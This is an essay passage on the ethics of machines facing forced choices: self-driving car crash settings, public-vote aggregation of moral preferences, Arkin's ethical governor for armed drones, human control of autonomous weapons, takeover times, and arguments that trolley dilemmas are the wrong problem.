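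The argument for a mandate assumes that people would choose selfishly. Surveys cited by Contissa and colleagues support this, since most respondents wanted other people to have impartial cars but preferred to ride in one that protected them. In a representative survey in Germany, however, Krügel found that participants were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. That survey presented traffic situations with varying risks, which are closer to real driving than a choice between certain deaths. If many people would choose an impartial setting anyway, there is less need for a mandate.

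The example also assumes that Ann is in front of other people's cars as often as she is inside her own. Suppose instead that she has only *p* encounters on foot for each one as a passenger. Her risk is 0.05*p* if everyone is selfish and 0.02 if everyone is impartial, so she is better off in the selfish world when *p* is below 0.4. In that case, a mandatory setting is a sacrifice for her, and its supporters need to appeal to fairness towards people on foot instead of her own interest.

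Insurance could also change the payoffs. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. Ann's selfish setting lowers her own risk by 0.02 and raises Ben's by 0.05. If she valued both lives equally, a premium that reflected the full value of Ben's life would cost her more than the protection was worth to her. But compensation for a death may be well below that value, and rich passengers could pay for priority over pedestrians.

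A mandate would also backfire if it kept enough people in ordinary cars. Forced choices may be rare, and if automated cars are much safer in everyday driving, people refusing to use them could cause more deaths than the impartial setting prevented.

Even if all the assumptions hold, Gogoll and Müller's argument counts only against selfish settings. A regulator could cap *w* at 1 and leave passengers free to be altruistic. This seems to fit Millar's point about autonomy better than either full choice or a single setting, although altruism can also affect bystanders. A passenger who sets *w* at 0.5 in the parked-van case spares the cyclist but exposes the person in the parked car to a risk of 0.03.

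### A system that learns from votes

The public cannot vote on every possible crash, so a policy chosen by the public needs a way to extend people's answers to new situations. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that does this using answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a car with failed brakes should spare. They intend it only for cases where the car has no technical means of avoiding the dilemma and the law does not determine what it should do.

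Each visitor to the site sees 13 pairs of outcomes and picks one from each pair. The researchers had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome with 23 numbers. Three record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are. The other 20 count the victims of each type, such as a female doctor, a pregnant woman or a dog.

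**Modelling each voter.** The program gives every voter a list of 23 weights, *β*, one for each number. The probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

$$P(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

The dot means multiplying each difference between the outcomes by its weight and adding the results, and Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The program searches for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

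A car could not run 1.3 million voters' models in a split second, so the program averages the models' weights into one list beforehand.

In an emergency, the car scores each available outcome using weights averaged across voters and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, given the averaged model, this outcome is a winner under most common voting rules, so designers don't have to pick between them.

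Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose three voters all give a pedestrian's death a weight of −1, and give a passenger's death −0.9, −0.9 and −2.4. Two of the three would slightly prefer that the passenger die. But the average weight for the passenger is −1.4, so the car hits the pedestrian, because the third voter's strong preference outweighs the slight preferences of the other two.

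The researchers compared the averaged model with a standard voting rule, the Borda count, applied to a sample of the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. These figures show that averaging loses little, but they don't measure how accurate the individual models are. Each voter made about 14 comparisons on average, which is not many for estimating 23 weights. In a test with artificial voters and only ten features, the method picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100.

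Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from hasty or uninformed answers to cancel out. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but averaging won't remove a prejudice that most voters share. They also mention a related system for a food charity in Pittsburgh, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy. A small, well-informed group seems to give better models, but it is much harder to claim that such a group represents the public.

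As it stands, the system could not handle the parked-van case. Its data describe people outside the car only as pedestrians, so they cannot represent the cyclist or the person in the parked car. They also leave out probabilities, so a risk of 0.10 and a risk of 0.04 would both count as a death. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of probabilities and degrees of harm is a limitation, and that including gender and profession at all is contentious.

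Averaging can also be unfair to minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a simplified population of two groups with equally strong preferences, where the members of each group agree with one another. They found that the minority wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and that the share it wins falls as the groups disagree more. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. By their formula, a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes when the angle is 90 degrees and about 13% when it is 150 degrees.

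The result is worse when people answer strategically. The majority can exaggerate its views to cancel out the minority's, and Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups settle into stable answers. One alternative is to pick a voter at random for each decision and follow that person's preferences. The minority then wins a share of disputes proportional to its size, and nobody gains by lying. But a pedestrian's survival would depend on which voter was picked, and few people would want a car to decide that way.

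### The Ethical Decision Head

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) presents a component that learns priorities through training instead of an explicit vote. It would take over from a car's normal software when braking cannot prevent a collision, and choose between keeping course, swerving left and swerving right. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method also used for chatbots. People compare pairs of actions and say which is more ethical, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and the component learns by trial and error to take actions that this model scores highly.

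The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction, so the component never drove a car, even in simulation. A written codebook gave the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians, which was swerving left in 100 scenarios, keeping course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The human feedback came from two people at a college who had never studied ethical theory.

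After training with this feedback, the component matched the codebook in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers removed the feedback and rewarded the component directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm, and that the component had faithfully learned the ethics people practise.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The component never swerved left in the 200 scenarios when it was trained on feedback, although this was the correct action in half of them. A preference for inaction could explain why it often kept course, but not why it would swerve right but never left. Mbrice and colleagues report that the model of the raters' preferences had fitted noise in the data, so a technical failure is at least as likely an explanation. The accuracy score measures agreement with the codebook, so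 it cannot show that the component learned what the raters wanted. The 90.3% is also the highest point on a training curve, so it is a poor comparison for a final test score.

A second version, labelled Kantian, was trained to keep course in every scenario, and it did. Mbrice and colleagues treat this only as a check that the training worked, since a program that ignored its input would have done equally well. They also do not generalize from their two raters to people in general. The study does illustrate how a developer who trains a car on human judgments may be unable to tell a moral preference from a fault in the training.

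### Whether public preferences have moral authority

Critics object that preferences may be prejudiced. Moral Machine respondents tended to spare people of high social status, and a car that copied them would treat a homeless person's life as worth less than an executive's. More careful surveys might remove some of this prejudice, but they would still show only what people think is right, which may differ from what is right. If 70% of a city's residents wanted cars to protect passengers at cyclists' expense, a cyclist could still reasonably object that her life counts for less.

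Answers about single cases also may not combine into a policy. Suppose a third of the public ranks the options in the parked-van case as left, right, brake. Another third ranks them right, brake, left, and the rest brake, left, right. Two-thirds then prefer left to right, two-thirds prefer right to braking, and two-thirds prefer braking to left, so whatever the car does, most people would prefer something else. Noothigattu and colleagues avoid such cycles by giving every outcome a single score, but this imposes a consistent order that the public does not have. Someone judging one crash may also overlook the wider effects of a rule, such as a fall in helmet use.

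Hölzer reports that Paulo and Kirchmair defend a more modest role for public opinion. They want surveys to inform regulators without binding them, and they do not think morality is simply whatever most people believe. They adopt a method from Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Researchers first "launder" the public's preferences by screening out bias, for example by letting respondents choose to treat everybody equally. They then compare the remaining preferences with the main moral theories. A policy has more support the better it fits both the preferences and the theories.

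Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a way to decide questions that surveys and ethical theories leave open. One such question is whether cars should spare the young before the old. They find that survey results are mixed and that theories conflict, since utilitarians might favour younger people while Kantians reject any distinction based on personal features. The human right to equality then counts against using age.

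This reply deals fairly well with prejudice, because a popular preference can fail the other tests, but it is less helpful for reaching a decision. Hölzer objects that the method doesn't explain how to balance opinion against theory, and that human rights may rule out some policies without identifying a single correct one. In the parked-van case, for example, a serious moral theory supports each of the three options: braking, swerving left and swerving right. None depends on anyone's age, sex or status, so the tie-breaker does not obviously favour any of them.

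Another approach looks for rules that can be justified to everyone they affect. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rawls argued in his later work that citizens should settle basic political questions with reasons that others of any religion or philosophy could reasonably accept. A preference then counts only if an acceptable reason supports it. The fact that most people like executives would not justify anything to the homeless person, but the fact that fewer people will die is at least the right kind of reason to give a cyclist.

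But "nobody should put a safe person in danger to rescue someone else" is also a reason that anyone could accept, and it supports braking. Reasonable people may weigh these two reasons differently, and that disagreement led to the proposal for a vote. A vote could still choose among the rules that pass this test. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for future versions of their system, in which ethical and legal principles apply first and the car uses the public's choice only where they give no answer.

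## Withholding action or handing the choice to a person

Even if the public chooses the rules, a machine still has to apply them. Some writers think no machine should settle a moral dilemma, whoever wrote its rules. In their view, the machine should either refrain from acting or pass the choice to a person who can understand the situation and answer for the result.

This view is most persuasive for armed systems. A weapon that does not fire usually adds no danger, but a car that does nothing keeps moving towards the pedestrian. An attack is also meant to kill, whereas nobody who programs a car to swerve wants the cyclist hurt. In Foot's terms, attacking injures people, while holding fire at worst breaks the weaker duty to aid.

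### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology turned this idea into software. They named their ethical governor after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that release a weapon, and works in five steps:

1. It turns sensor data and intelligence into statements about the target, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital. If the sensors have not identified the target with enough certainty, the attack stops here.
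2. It checks the attack against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when a force may fire during a mission. Breaking one prohibition is enough to block the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation. The mission's orders must require an attack on this kind of target, because permission alone is not enough.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would keep damage to civilians and buildings acceptable, given the target's military importance on a scale from 1 to 5.
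5. If it finds one, the weapon may fire. If not, the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason to the operator.

The group tested a prototype on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because one of its prohibitions protects cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it approved the attack.

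The second result shows that the governor is only partly a veto. Its prohibitions are absolute, but when none applies, it weighs civilian deaths against military importance. It also evaluates the most effective weapon first and moves to a weaker one only if the damage would be unacceptable. In the test's invented figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a missile had a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. The governor approved the bomb, so it never evaluated the missile, which might have spared the taxi.

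In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that machines could eventually hold their fire where soldiers do not. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot to protect himself. A robot does not need to protect itself, so a commander can let it wait for certainty, even if that means losing it. It also does not need to feel fear or anger. Arkin cites a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office in which about 10% of soldiers and marines surveyed in Iraq said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report doing so.

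This compares the known failings of soldiers with a machine that does not yet exist. Arkin says it is too early to know whether the project will succeed, and he lists distinguishing fighters from civilians as one of the daunting problems that remain. If the sensors label a farmer as a fighter, the governor will approve the attack. He also told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he gets little or no feedback from the US Department of Defense, so he doesn't know whether it intends to use the design.

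Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe how people could overrule the governor. One operator can stop an approved attack immediately. To allow an attack that the governor has blocked, two authorised people must confirm it separately after reading which prohibitions it would break, and the system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. The researchers suggest that it may be wise to leave out this second override, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". That claim is too strong, because the governor could still approve an attack that it should have blocked.

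The same design makes the operator accept responsibility before a mission can start, by reading and accepting each obligation to use force and typing their name. In the published test, one experimenter posing as an untrained user tried two missions, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test did not examine whether operators who read them make better decisions.

### An enemy squad among children

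The squad in Hicks, barricaded in a small building with a dozen children, is a harder case than the funeral. Suppose an attack would give each child a 0.25 chance of dying, for a total of three expected deaths. If the weapon waits, there is a 0.4 chance that the squad will escape and kill ten people in an attack on a village, for a total of four expected deaths. With these invented figures, a machine that minimises expected harm would attack.

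Whether the governor attacks depends on the ratings of the damage and the target. A prohibition would block the attack outright if the building were a hospital, but an ordinary house has no such protection. The prototype allows high damage to civilians only for a target of importance 5. If three expected deaths among children count as high damage, the weapon attacks when the squad is rated 5 but not when it is rated 4. The people in the village affect the calculation only through the squad's rating, which a person assigns before anyone knows that children will be there.

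There are good reasons to hold fire even when attacking would cause fewer expected deaths. The risk to the children is immediate and the weapon would cause it, while the attack on the village depends on what the squad decides and on whether anyone stops it. The 0.4 is also a guess, and waiting becomes the better option if the true figure is below 0.3. Waiting also leaves time for other options, such as the smoke or human support that Hicks suggests. If an aircraft could follow the squad and stop it away from civilians half the time, the expected deaths from waiting would fall from four to two.

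The argument weakens as the threat becomes more immediate. If the squad is already firing on the village from the house, holding back no longer leaves time for a better option to appear. A force sent to protect the villagers also has a stronger duty to them than a passer-by would. And if every machine held its fire whenever children were present, armed groups would have a reason to keep children near them, much as cars that targeted helmeted riders would give riders a reason not to wear helmets. A person deciding on the spot would face the same conflict, but could ask who is in the house, judge whether the threat is real, and explain the decision afterwards.

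### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want weapons to remain under meaningful human control. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it seems to require at least that someone understands what the weapon is likely to hit, has enough time and information to stop it, and is accountable for the attack. A person who approves a target every few seconds from a label on a screen is involved in each attack but has little control over it.

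*Ethical Considerations for the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Michael, 2019) sets out three arrangements that military writers distinguish. With a human in the loop, a person selects the targets, as with the Reaper drone. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it, as with the Phalanx gun that defends ships. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. Michael, a US Air Force major, concludes that the American military is justified in using weapons with a human on the loop. In *Brave New Warfare*, Larkin (2011) would limit lethal autonomy mainly by the type of target. He thinks it works best against enemy weapons systems and aircraft in highly scripted settings, and less well against people. Under that limit, the military would not send an autonomous weapon against Hicks's squad.

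Arkin's governor fits none of these arrangements neatly. Its operator approves the kinds of target beforehand and can stop an attack, but need not confirm each one. Arkin compares the robot to a soldier with a mission and says that a human is still in the loop at the highest level. But the comparison leaves out that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. This matters for control because someone who authorised attacks on enemy squads a day earlier has not decided to attack a particular house with children in it.

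Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, argues that meaningful accountability is impossible without meaningful human control. The Red Cross goes further, insisting in a statement quoted in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that people should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines. That principle would count against even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, so Arkin's argument from better performance does not refute it. But the principle is hard to apply to every machine, because a car choosing between a pedestrian and a cyclist also makes a life-and-death decision, and there is no time to involve a person.

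International talks have not settled how much human control the law should require. A UN expert group has been discussing weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that governments debated the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The group agreed on a non-binding text in September 2026. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States had sought flexibility in the passages on human judgment.

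In November 2026, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two more years to develop rules. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and that the agreement left open whether the rules would be binding. So the convention still has no specific rule on when a person must make the decision to attack. The existing laws of war still require the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Red Cross wants a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. Such a treaty would leave the decision about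 the house to a person.

### When holding back is not an option

A veto sorts a machine's possible actions into forbidden and allowed. If it forbids all of them, the machine does nothing, which resolves the conflict only if doing nothing is itself permissible. Arkin's governor depends on this condition, because when it forbids an attack, the aircraft flies on without attacking.

A moving car has no equivalent. If the software in the parked-van case ruled out braking and both swerves, the car would reach the pedestrian at 50 km/h after about 0.7 s, which is worse for him than braking. Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, raises the general problem that fixed rules against causing harm leave a vehicle with no course of action when every option causes harm. His example is a car that must hit either ten children crossing the road or one person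 on the pavement.

The usual substitute is a fallback manoeuvre, but this can also leave somebody in danger. Braking in lane can endanger a pedestrian, and an aircraft without power needs a place to land. A rescue robot can safely stand still, but the people it was sent to help may die in the meantime.

Some weapons are in the same position. If a missile flying at 300 m/s appears 6 km from a ship, it will arrive in 20 s, and people on board may die if the ship's defensive gun does not fire. A supervisor could stop the gun if the radar had mistaken an airliner for a missile, but would have less than 20 s to discover the mistake. A guided missile already in flight cannot withhold action either, because it will come down somewhere. The case for a human veto is therefore strongest for attacks that can safely be postponed.

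### The time a handover takes

Handing the choice to a person avoids the limits of a veto if the person can act in time. The condition is

$$t_{\text{link}} + t_{\text{person}} + t_{\text{manoeuvre}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

where the terms on the left are the time for information and commands to travel, the time the person needs to understand and decide, and the time the machine needs to carry out the decision.

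Drivers need much longer than the 0.8 s available in the parked-van case. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 s between a request to take over and the driver's first response. The averages in individual experiments ranged from about 0.7 s to nearly 20 s. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), a simulator study without time pressure. These are the times drivers took to resume control, and a driver who has just grabbed the wheel may not yet have compared the risks to a cyclist and a person in a parked car.

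A car with enough time to hand over control will usually have enough room to stop. At 50 km/h it travels about 37 m in 2.7 s, while the car in the parked-van case needs only 16 m to stop. At any speed below about 138 km/h, a car with the same brakes and reaction time can stop in less distance than it would travel in 2.7 s. On a wet road with half the grip, that limit drops to about 69 km/h. Handover is of little use in a sudden forced choice, except when the brakes have failed or the car is going fast on a slippery road. It is better suited to problems the car can foresee, such as roadworks it cannot interpret.

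A remote operator faces the same delay plus the time for signals to travel. Each signal relayed by a geostationary satellite covers about 72,000 km, so sending a picture to the operator and a command back takes nearly half a second. In the parked-van case, that alone would use up more than half the time available. Mobile networks on land are faster, but an operator who supervises several vehicles must also work out which one needs help and what is around it. Researchers have measured takeover times far more often for drivers than for remote operators, and a figure for one kind of control room may not hold for another.

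Designers also cannot rely on a person responding. In the classification Narayanan describes, a level 3 driver must be ready to take back control when asked, but a level 4 car must cope even if the driver ignores the request, so it needs its own way to handle forced choices. Narayanan also considers cars that take control from their drivers. Because a machine can brake within a fraction of a second, lack of time is sometimes a reason to give it control.

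Handing the choice to a person does not settle what that person should choose. A driver with ten seconds to decide in the parked-van case would still have to weigh the cyclist's risk against the pedestrian's. But the driver might have information that the car lacks, might think of an option that its planner did not generate, and might be able to answer for the decision.

### Drones making forced landings

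In AOPA's *The hardest decision you will have to make*, Steve Rhode, chief pilot of a fire department in North Carolina, describes searching at night for a missing child with autism when his drone began to land by itself with about 55% of its battery left. He had ten seconds' warning, and the drone was coming down over a row of townhouses. Rhode could still move it sideways, although its camera had frozen at an angle. He steered it past the roofs into a car park, where it narrowly missed vehicles and police officers. He attributes the result to 10% skill and 90% luck.

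The automatic landing was presumably a safety feature, but it didn't account for what was underneath the drone. Rhode could correct it in ten seconds because he was already flying the drone and knew the area. A supervisor watching twenty drones might have spent most of that time finding the right screen. When one person supervises that many drones, the software would need to compare landing sites itself, as the Ethan aircraft did when it was short of fuel, and let the supervisor change the choice if there is time.

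Afterwards, Rhode had to decide whether to fly the drone again, although the manufacturer could not tell him why it had come down. If he flew it on the next search, it might fall on somebody, but if he kept it on the ground, a missing person might go unfound. This choice is much better suited to a person than the landing was, because the fire department has hours or days to consider it and can borrow another drone, restrict flights over houses, or accept the risk only when a life is at stake.

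### Ships and rescue robots

Ships usually give people more time. Suppose a crewless cargo ship is crossing paths with a ferry approaching from its left. Under the international collision regulations of 1972, the ferry should give way and the cargo ship should keep its course and speed, but the ferry does not turn. The cargo ship would normally turn right, but there is a small fishing boat on that side, and the regulations discourage a turn to the left because the ferry might turn into the cargo ship's new path at the last moment. If the ships are four nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots, they will meet in 12 minutes.

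The software can alert an operator on shore, who can radio the ferry and may remove the dilemma. If the cargo ship must start its manoeuvre a mile before the meeting point, the operator has only nine of the 12 minutes to act. The ship also needs a default, such as slowing down, in case nobody answers. A strict veto on breaking the rules would be a mistake here, since the regulations allow a ship to depart from them to avoid immediate danger.

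The duty to rescue people at sea can also conflict with the safety of a ship, its cargo and the people aboard. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires countries to make the masters of their ships help people in danger of being lost, as far as they can without serious danger to the ship, its crew or its passengers. It makes no such exception for cargo. Suppose a crewless ship is 40 miles from a life raft and has to sail through a storm that may wash containers overboard. The ship should go unless the storm seriously endangers the ship itself, because the people's lives matter more than the containers. If three engineers are aboard for repairs, the choice is harder because the detour puts them at risk too. At 16 knots the trip takes two and a half hours, so the operator has time to speak to the engineers and the coastguard. The ship can start towards the raft in the meantime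 and turn back if they decide against the rescue.

Both ship cases are invented from existing rules, because little has been written about the ethics of crewless ships compared with cars. Little has been written about rescue robots either. One of the clearest experiments is still Winfield's, in which a rescuer robot dithered between two robots heading for a hole. In the neighbouring field of health care, Arkin's group has moved beyond pure restraint. Arkin described an "intervening" version of the ethical governor in an interview with Weng.

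A robot can start acting while a person decides what it should do. Suppose a search robot in a collapsed building has detected two trapped people, each four minutes away in opposite directions, and an operator needs two minutes to decide whom it should reach first. If the robot waits, it arrives at the chosen person after six minutes. If it sets off towards one of them at once, it arrives after four minutes when the operator agrees, and after eight when the operator sends it back the other way. Setting off at once is faster on average if the robot's first choice matches the operator's more than half the time. But when the choices differ, the robot arrives two minutes later than if it had waited, and that delay may kill somebody who is bleeding badly. The robot may also lose its radio link under the rubble, so its designers have to give it some order of priority even if they want a person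 to decide.

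## Treating forced choices as the wrong problem

The views so far differ on what a machine should do when it cannot avoid harm, but they share the premise that designers should work it out. Many engineers and some philosophers think designers should instead keep machines out of forced choices, and that attention to these cases takes effort away from decisions that affect far more people.

According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, a former manager at the driverless taxi company Waymo, said that journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers do not. He explained that engineers design the car never to get into such a situation and never to react too late. Volvo Autonomous Solutions also disputes the premise of the trolley problem. Robohub's *Letting policymakers handle the trolley problem* (2016)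 called the dilemma "super-rare" and ranked it well below the everyday ethical questions that developers have to solve first.

Twohig is describing a design goal, and only crash records can show whether cars meet it. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* gives a reason to expect that they mostly will. A driver faces a real trolley problem only if he notices the coming collision in time to consider another path, the only other path also leads to a fatal collision, and he can still steer onto it. An automated car quick enough to choose between two collisions will often be quick enough to avoid both. This is a good argument about trolley cases, but forced choices can arise under much weaker conditions. The parked-van case has three options, and none of them is certain to kill anyone.

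The same article warns that the public will overestimate a vivid danger and that regulators will delay cars that could save lives. About 40,200 people died on American roads in 2016. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, points out that alcohol, distraction, drugs or fatigue play a part in over 40% of fatal crashes, and estimates that self-driving cars could prevent at least 12,000 deaths a year in the United States. On that estimate, each month of delay would mean about 1,000 more deaths, although the figure assumes that everybody switches and that the new cars cause no fatal crashes of their own. The Moral Machine researchers have a similar concern, but they argue that ignoring the question could cause the delay, because people will refuse to use automated cars if they find the cars' behaviour in crashes unacceptable. Both arguments rest on predictions about public opinion, and neither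 seems strong enough to settle what designers should study.

### How trolley cases differ from driving

In 2016, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids listed differences between trolley cases and the programming of cars, two of which Nyholm (2023) restates in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. In a trolley case, everyone knows exactly what will happen on each track, while a car's designers can only estimate what might happen and how bad it would be. Trolley cases also leave out responsibility. When a student asks whether the person who pushes the man off the bridge would go to prison, the teacher usually says to ignore that and decide what is right. After a real crash, people ask at once who is to blame and who will pay.

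Fault before the crash also matters, a point Nyholm attributes to Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm. In trolley cases, the people on the tracks are equally innocent, but it can seem fair for a reckless road user to bear more of the risk. The Munich planner's responsibility term is based on this idea. Roff, drawing on Barbara Fried, adds that the decision-maker in a trolley case is an individual, the possible victims are identifiable people close by, and nobody considers what would happen if the same principle governed many cases. A carmaker, by contrast, is an institution that sets a policy for strangers.

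These differences make it unsafe to apply a verdict about a trolley case to a road case. Someone who accepts turning the trolley towards one person to save five has not yet said whether a car may put a 0.06 risk on a cyclist to remove a 0.10 risk from a pedestrian who stepped out carelessly. The differences are a reason to distrust trolley examples, but they don't show that cars will never have to distribute harm. A road case can include probabilities, fault and a policy for the whole fleet, as the parked-van case does.

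Nyholm and Smids also doubted that the philosophical literature on trolleys would help much, because it concentrates on topics such as killing and letting die. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White disagree. They find that the early papers by Foot and Thomson distinguish people who are involved in a dangerous situation from people who are not, and this distinction decides whether a car may swerve towards a cyclist. Nyholm now thinks the comparison is useful either way, since listing the differences is a good way to find out what matters on the road.

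### Preventing the choice by driving more slowly

The philosopher Allen Wood objects to trolley cases on moral grounds. Nyholm describes how Wood took up a remark by the novelist Dorothy Allison about a lifeboat that can reach either five people or one. Allison refused to choose and said the proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. Wood likewise thinks the only real moral issue in trolley cases is how the situation was allowed to arise.

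In the parked-van case, if the car had been travelling at 30 km/h, it would have covered 2.5 m before the brakes took effect and another 4.3 m while braking. It would have stopped after about 6.8 m, more than 3 m short of the pedestrian, with no need to swerve towards anyone. The table uses the same reaction time and braking for other speeds, and adds a case in which the pedestrian steps out only 5 m ahead.

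| Speed | Stopping distance | Impact speed if pedestrian is 10 m ahead | Impact speed if pedestrian is 5 m ahead | Time to drive 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 3.6 m | No impact | No impact | 180 s |
| 30 km/h | 6.8 m | No impact | 20 km/h | 120 s |
| 37 km/h | 9.7 m | No impact | 31 km/h | 97 s |
| 50 km/h | 16.2 m | 36 km/h | 48 km/h | 72 s |

Slowing down works better than any reasoning about the cyclist and the person in the parked car, because every option at 50 km/h leaves somebody at risk. This is the strongest argument for prevention, and it holds whichever moral theory a designer prefers.

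However, the car can't detect a pedestrian behind this van, so it would have to drive slowly past every parked vehicle that could hide one. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h adds 48 seconds to each kilometre of such street. Suppose cars drive 100 million kilometres a year on streets like this, and a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead once every 10 million kilometres. Driving at 50 km/h and braking in lane would then cause ten collisions and about one death. Driving at 30 km/h would prevent that death but add about 1.3 million hours of travel time, which is longer than anyone lives. Near a school, where pedestrians might step out ten times as often, it would add about 130,000 hours for each death prevented.

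These figures are invented, and slower traffic has other benefits, such as milder crashes of every kind, but some such comparison is unavoidable. A speed of 37 km/h would protect the pedestrian at 10 m for about half the extra time, but would do much less for the one at 5 m. Someone has to decide how close a pedestrian the car should be ready for, and passengers bear most of the burden of that protection through longer trips. Prevention therefore changes the moral choice from where to swerve to how fast to drive. This is a great improvement, since designers can make the choice calmly, nobody has been singled out for harm, and most of the danger disappears. Some forced choices remain, because at any practical speed a person can step out closer than the car can stop.

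Wood's question and the designer's question are therefore compatible. A ship should carry enough lifeboats, and its crew should still know whom to pick up first if one sinks.

### Braking as the best response

Another argument is that a car may sometimes be unable to stop in time but does not then face a dilemma. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, Davnall (2019) argues that the physics of vehicles makes the best emergency stop the right answer in all such cases. As Nyholm explains it, the claim is that when a car in normal working order has people or vehicles inside its braking distance, braking hard will always be safer than veering off.

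Braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip. In the parked-van case, using all of it to brake removes nearly half the energy of the crash, while using all of it to steer might still not avoid the pedestrian. So Davnall is probably right about the most common kind of city emergency, and the car doesn't need to consider the cyclist's risk.

The claim is too strong for faster roads. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, while the distance it covers while moving a given amount sideways grows only in proportion to speed. At 100 km/h, a car with the same brakes and reaction time needs about 57 m to stop, but in principle only about 28 m to move 2 m to the side. If a person appears 40 m ahead, a car braking hard would still hit them at about 59 km/h, but a swerve could miss them. A real swerve takes longer because the tyres need time to respond, and the car may skid.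 Even so, steering would sometimes save the person ahead and endanger somebody in the next lane. Davnall's argument also does not cover brake failure.

In a related objection, which Nyholm also reports, Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash will also have no time to make a meaningful choice. But the designers set the priorities beforehand, so the planner only has to compare paths, as it does in ordinary traffic. Limited computing time is a much smaller obstacle than the lack of room to steer.

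### Everyday choices and the planner's values

Himmelreich's main complaint is that the debate leaves out everyday situations. In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, Himmelreich (2018) argues that these could prove just as dangerous as extreme ones. His examples include approaching a crossing with poor visibility, turning left across oncoming traffic, and crossing a busy junction. Human drivers handle these by habit, each a little differently. Software needs specific instructions, such as how much to slow down when a hedge hides part of the pavement, and every car in the fleet will follow them many times a day.

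The scale also changes who should decide. In *Ethical challenges self-driving cars will face every day*, Himmelreich argues that these questions concern everybody in a city, so the city has to agree on answers that balance competing interests. A moral theory may be enough to guide one driver at a crossing, but it does not settle how much a city should slow its traffic for pedestrians when residents reasonably disagree.

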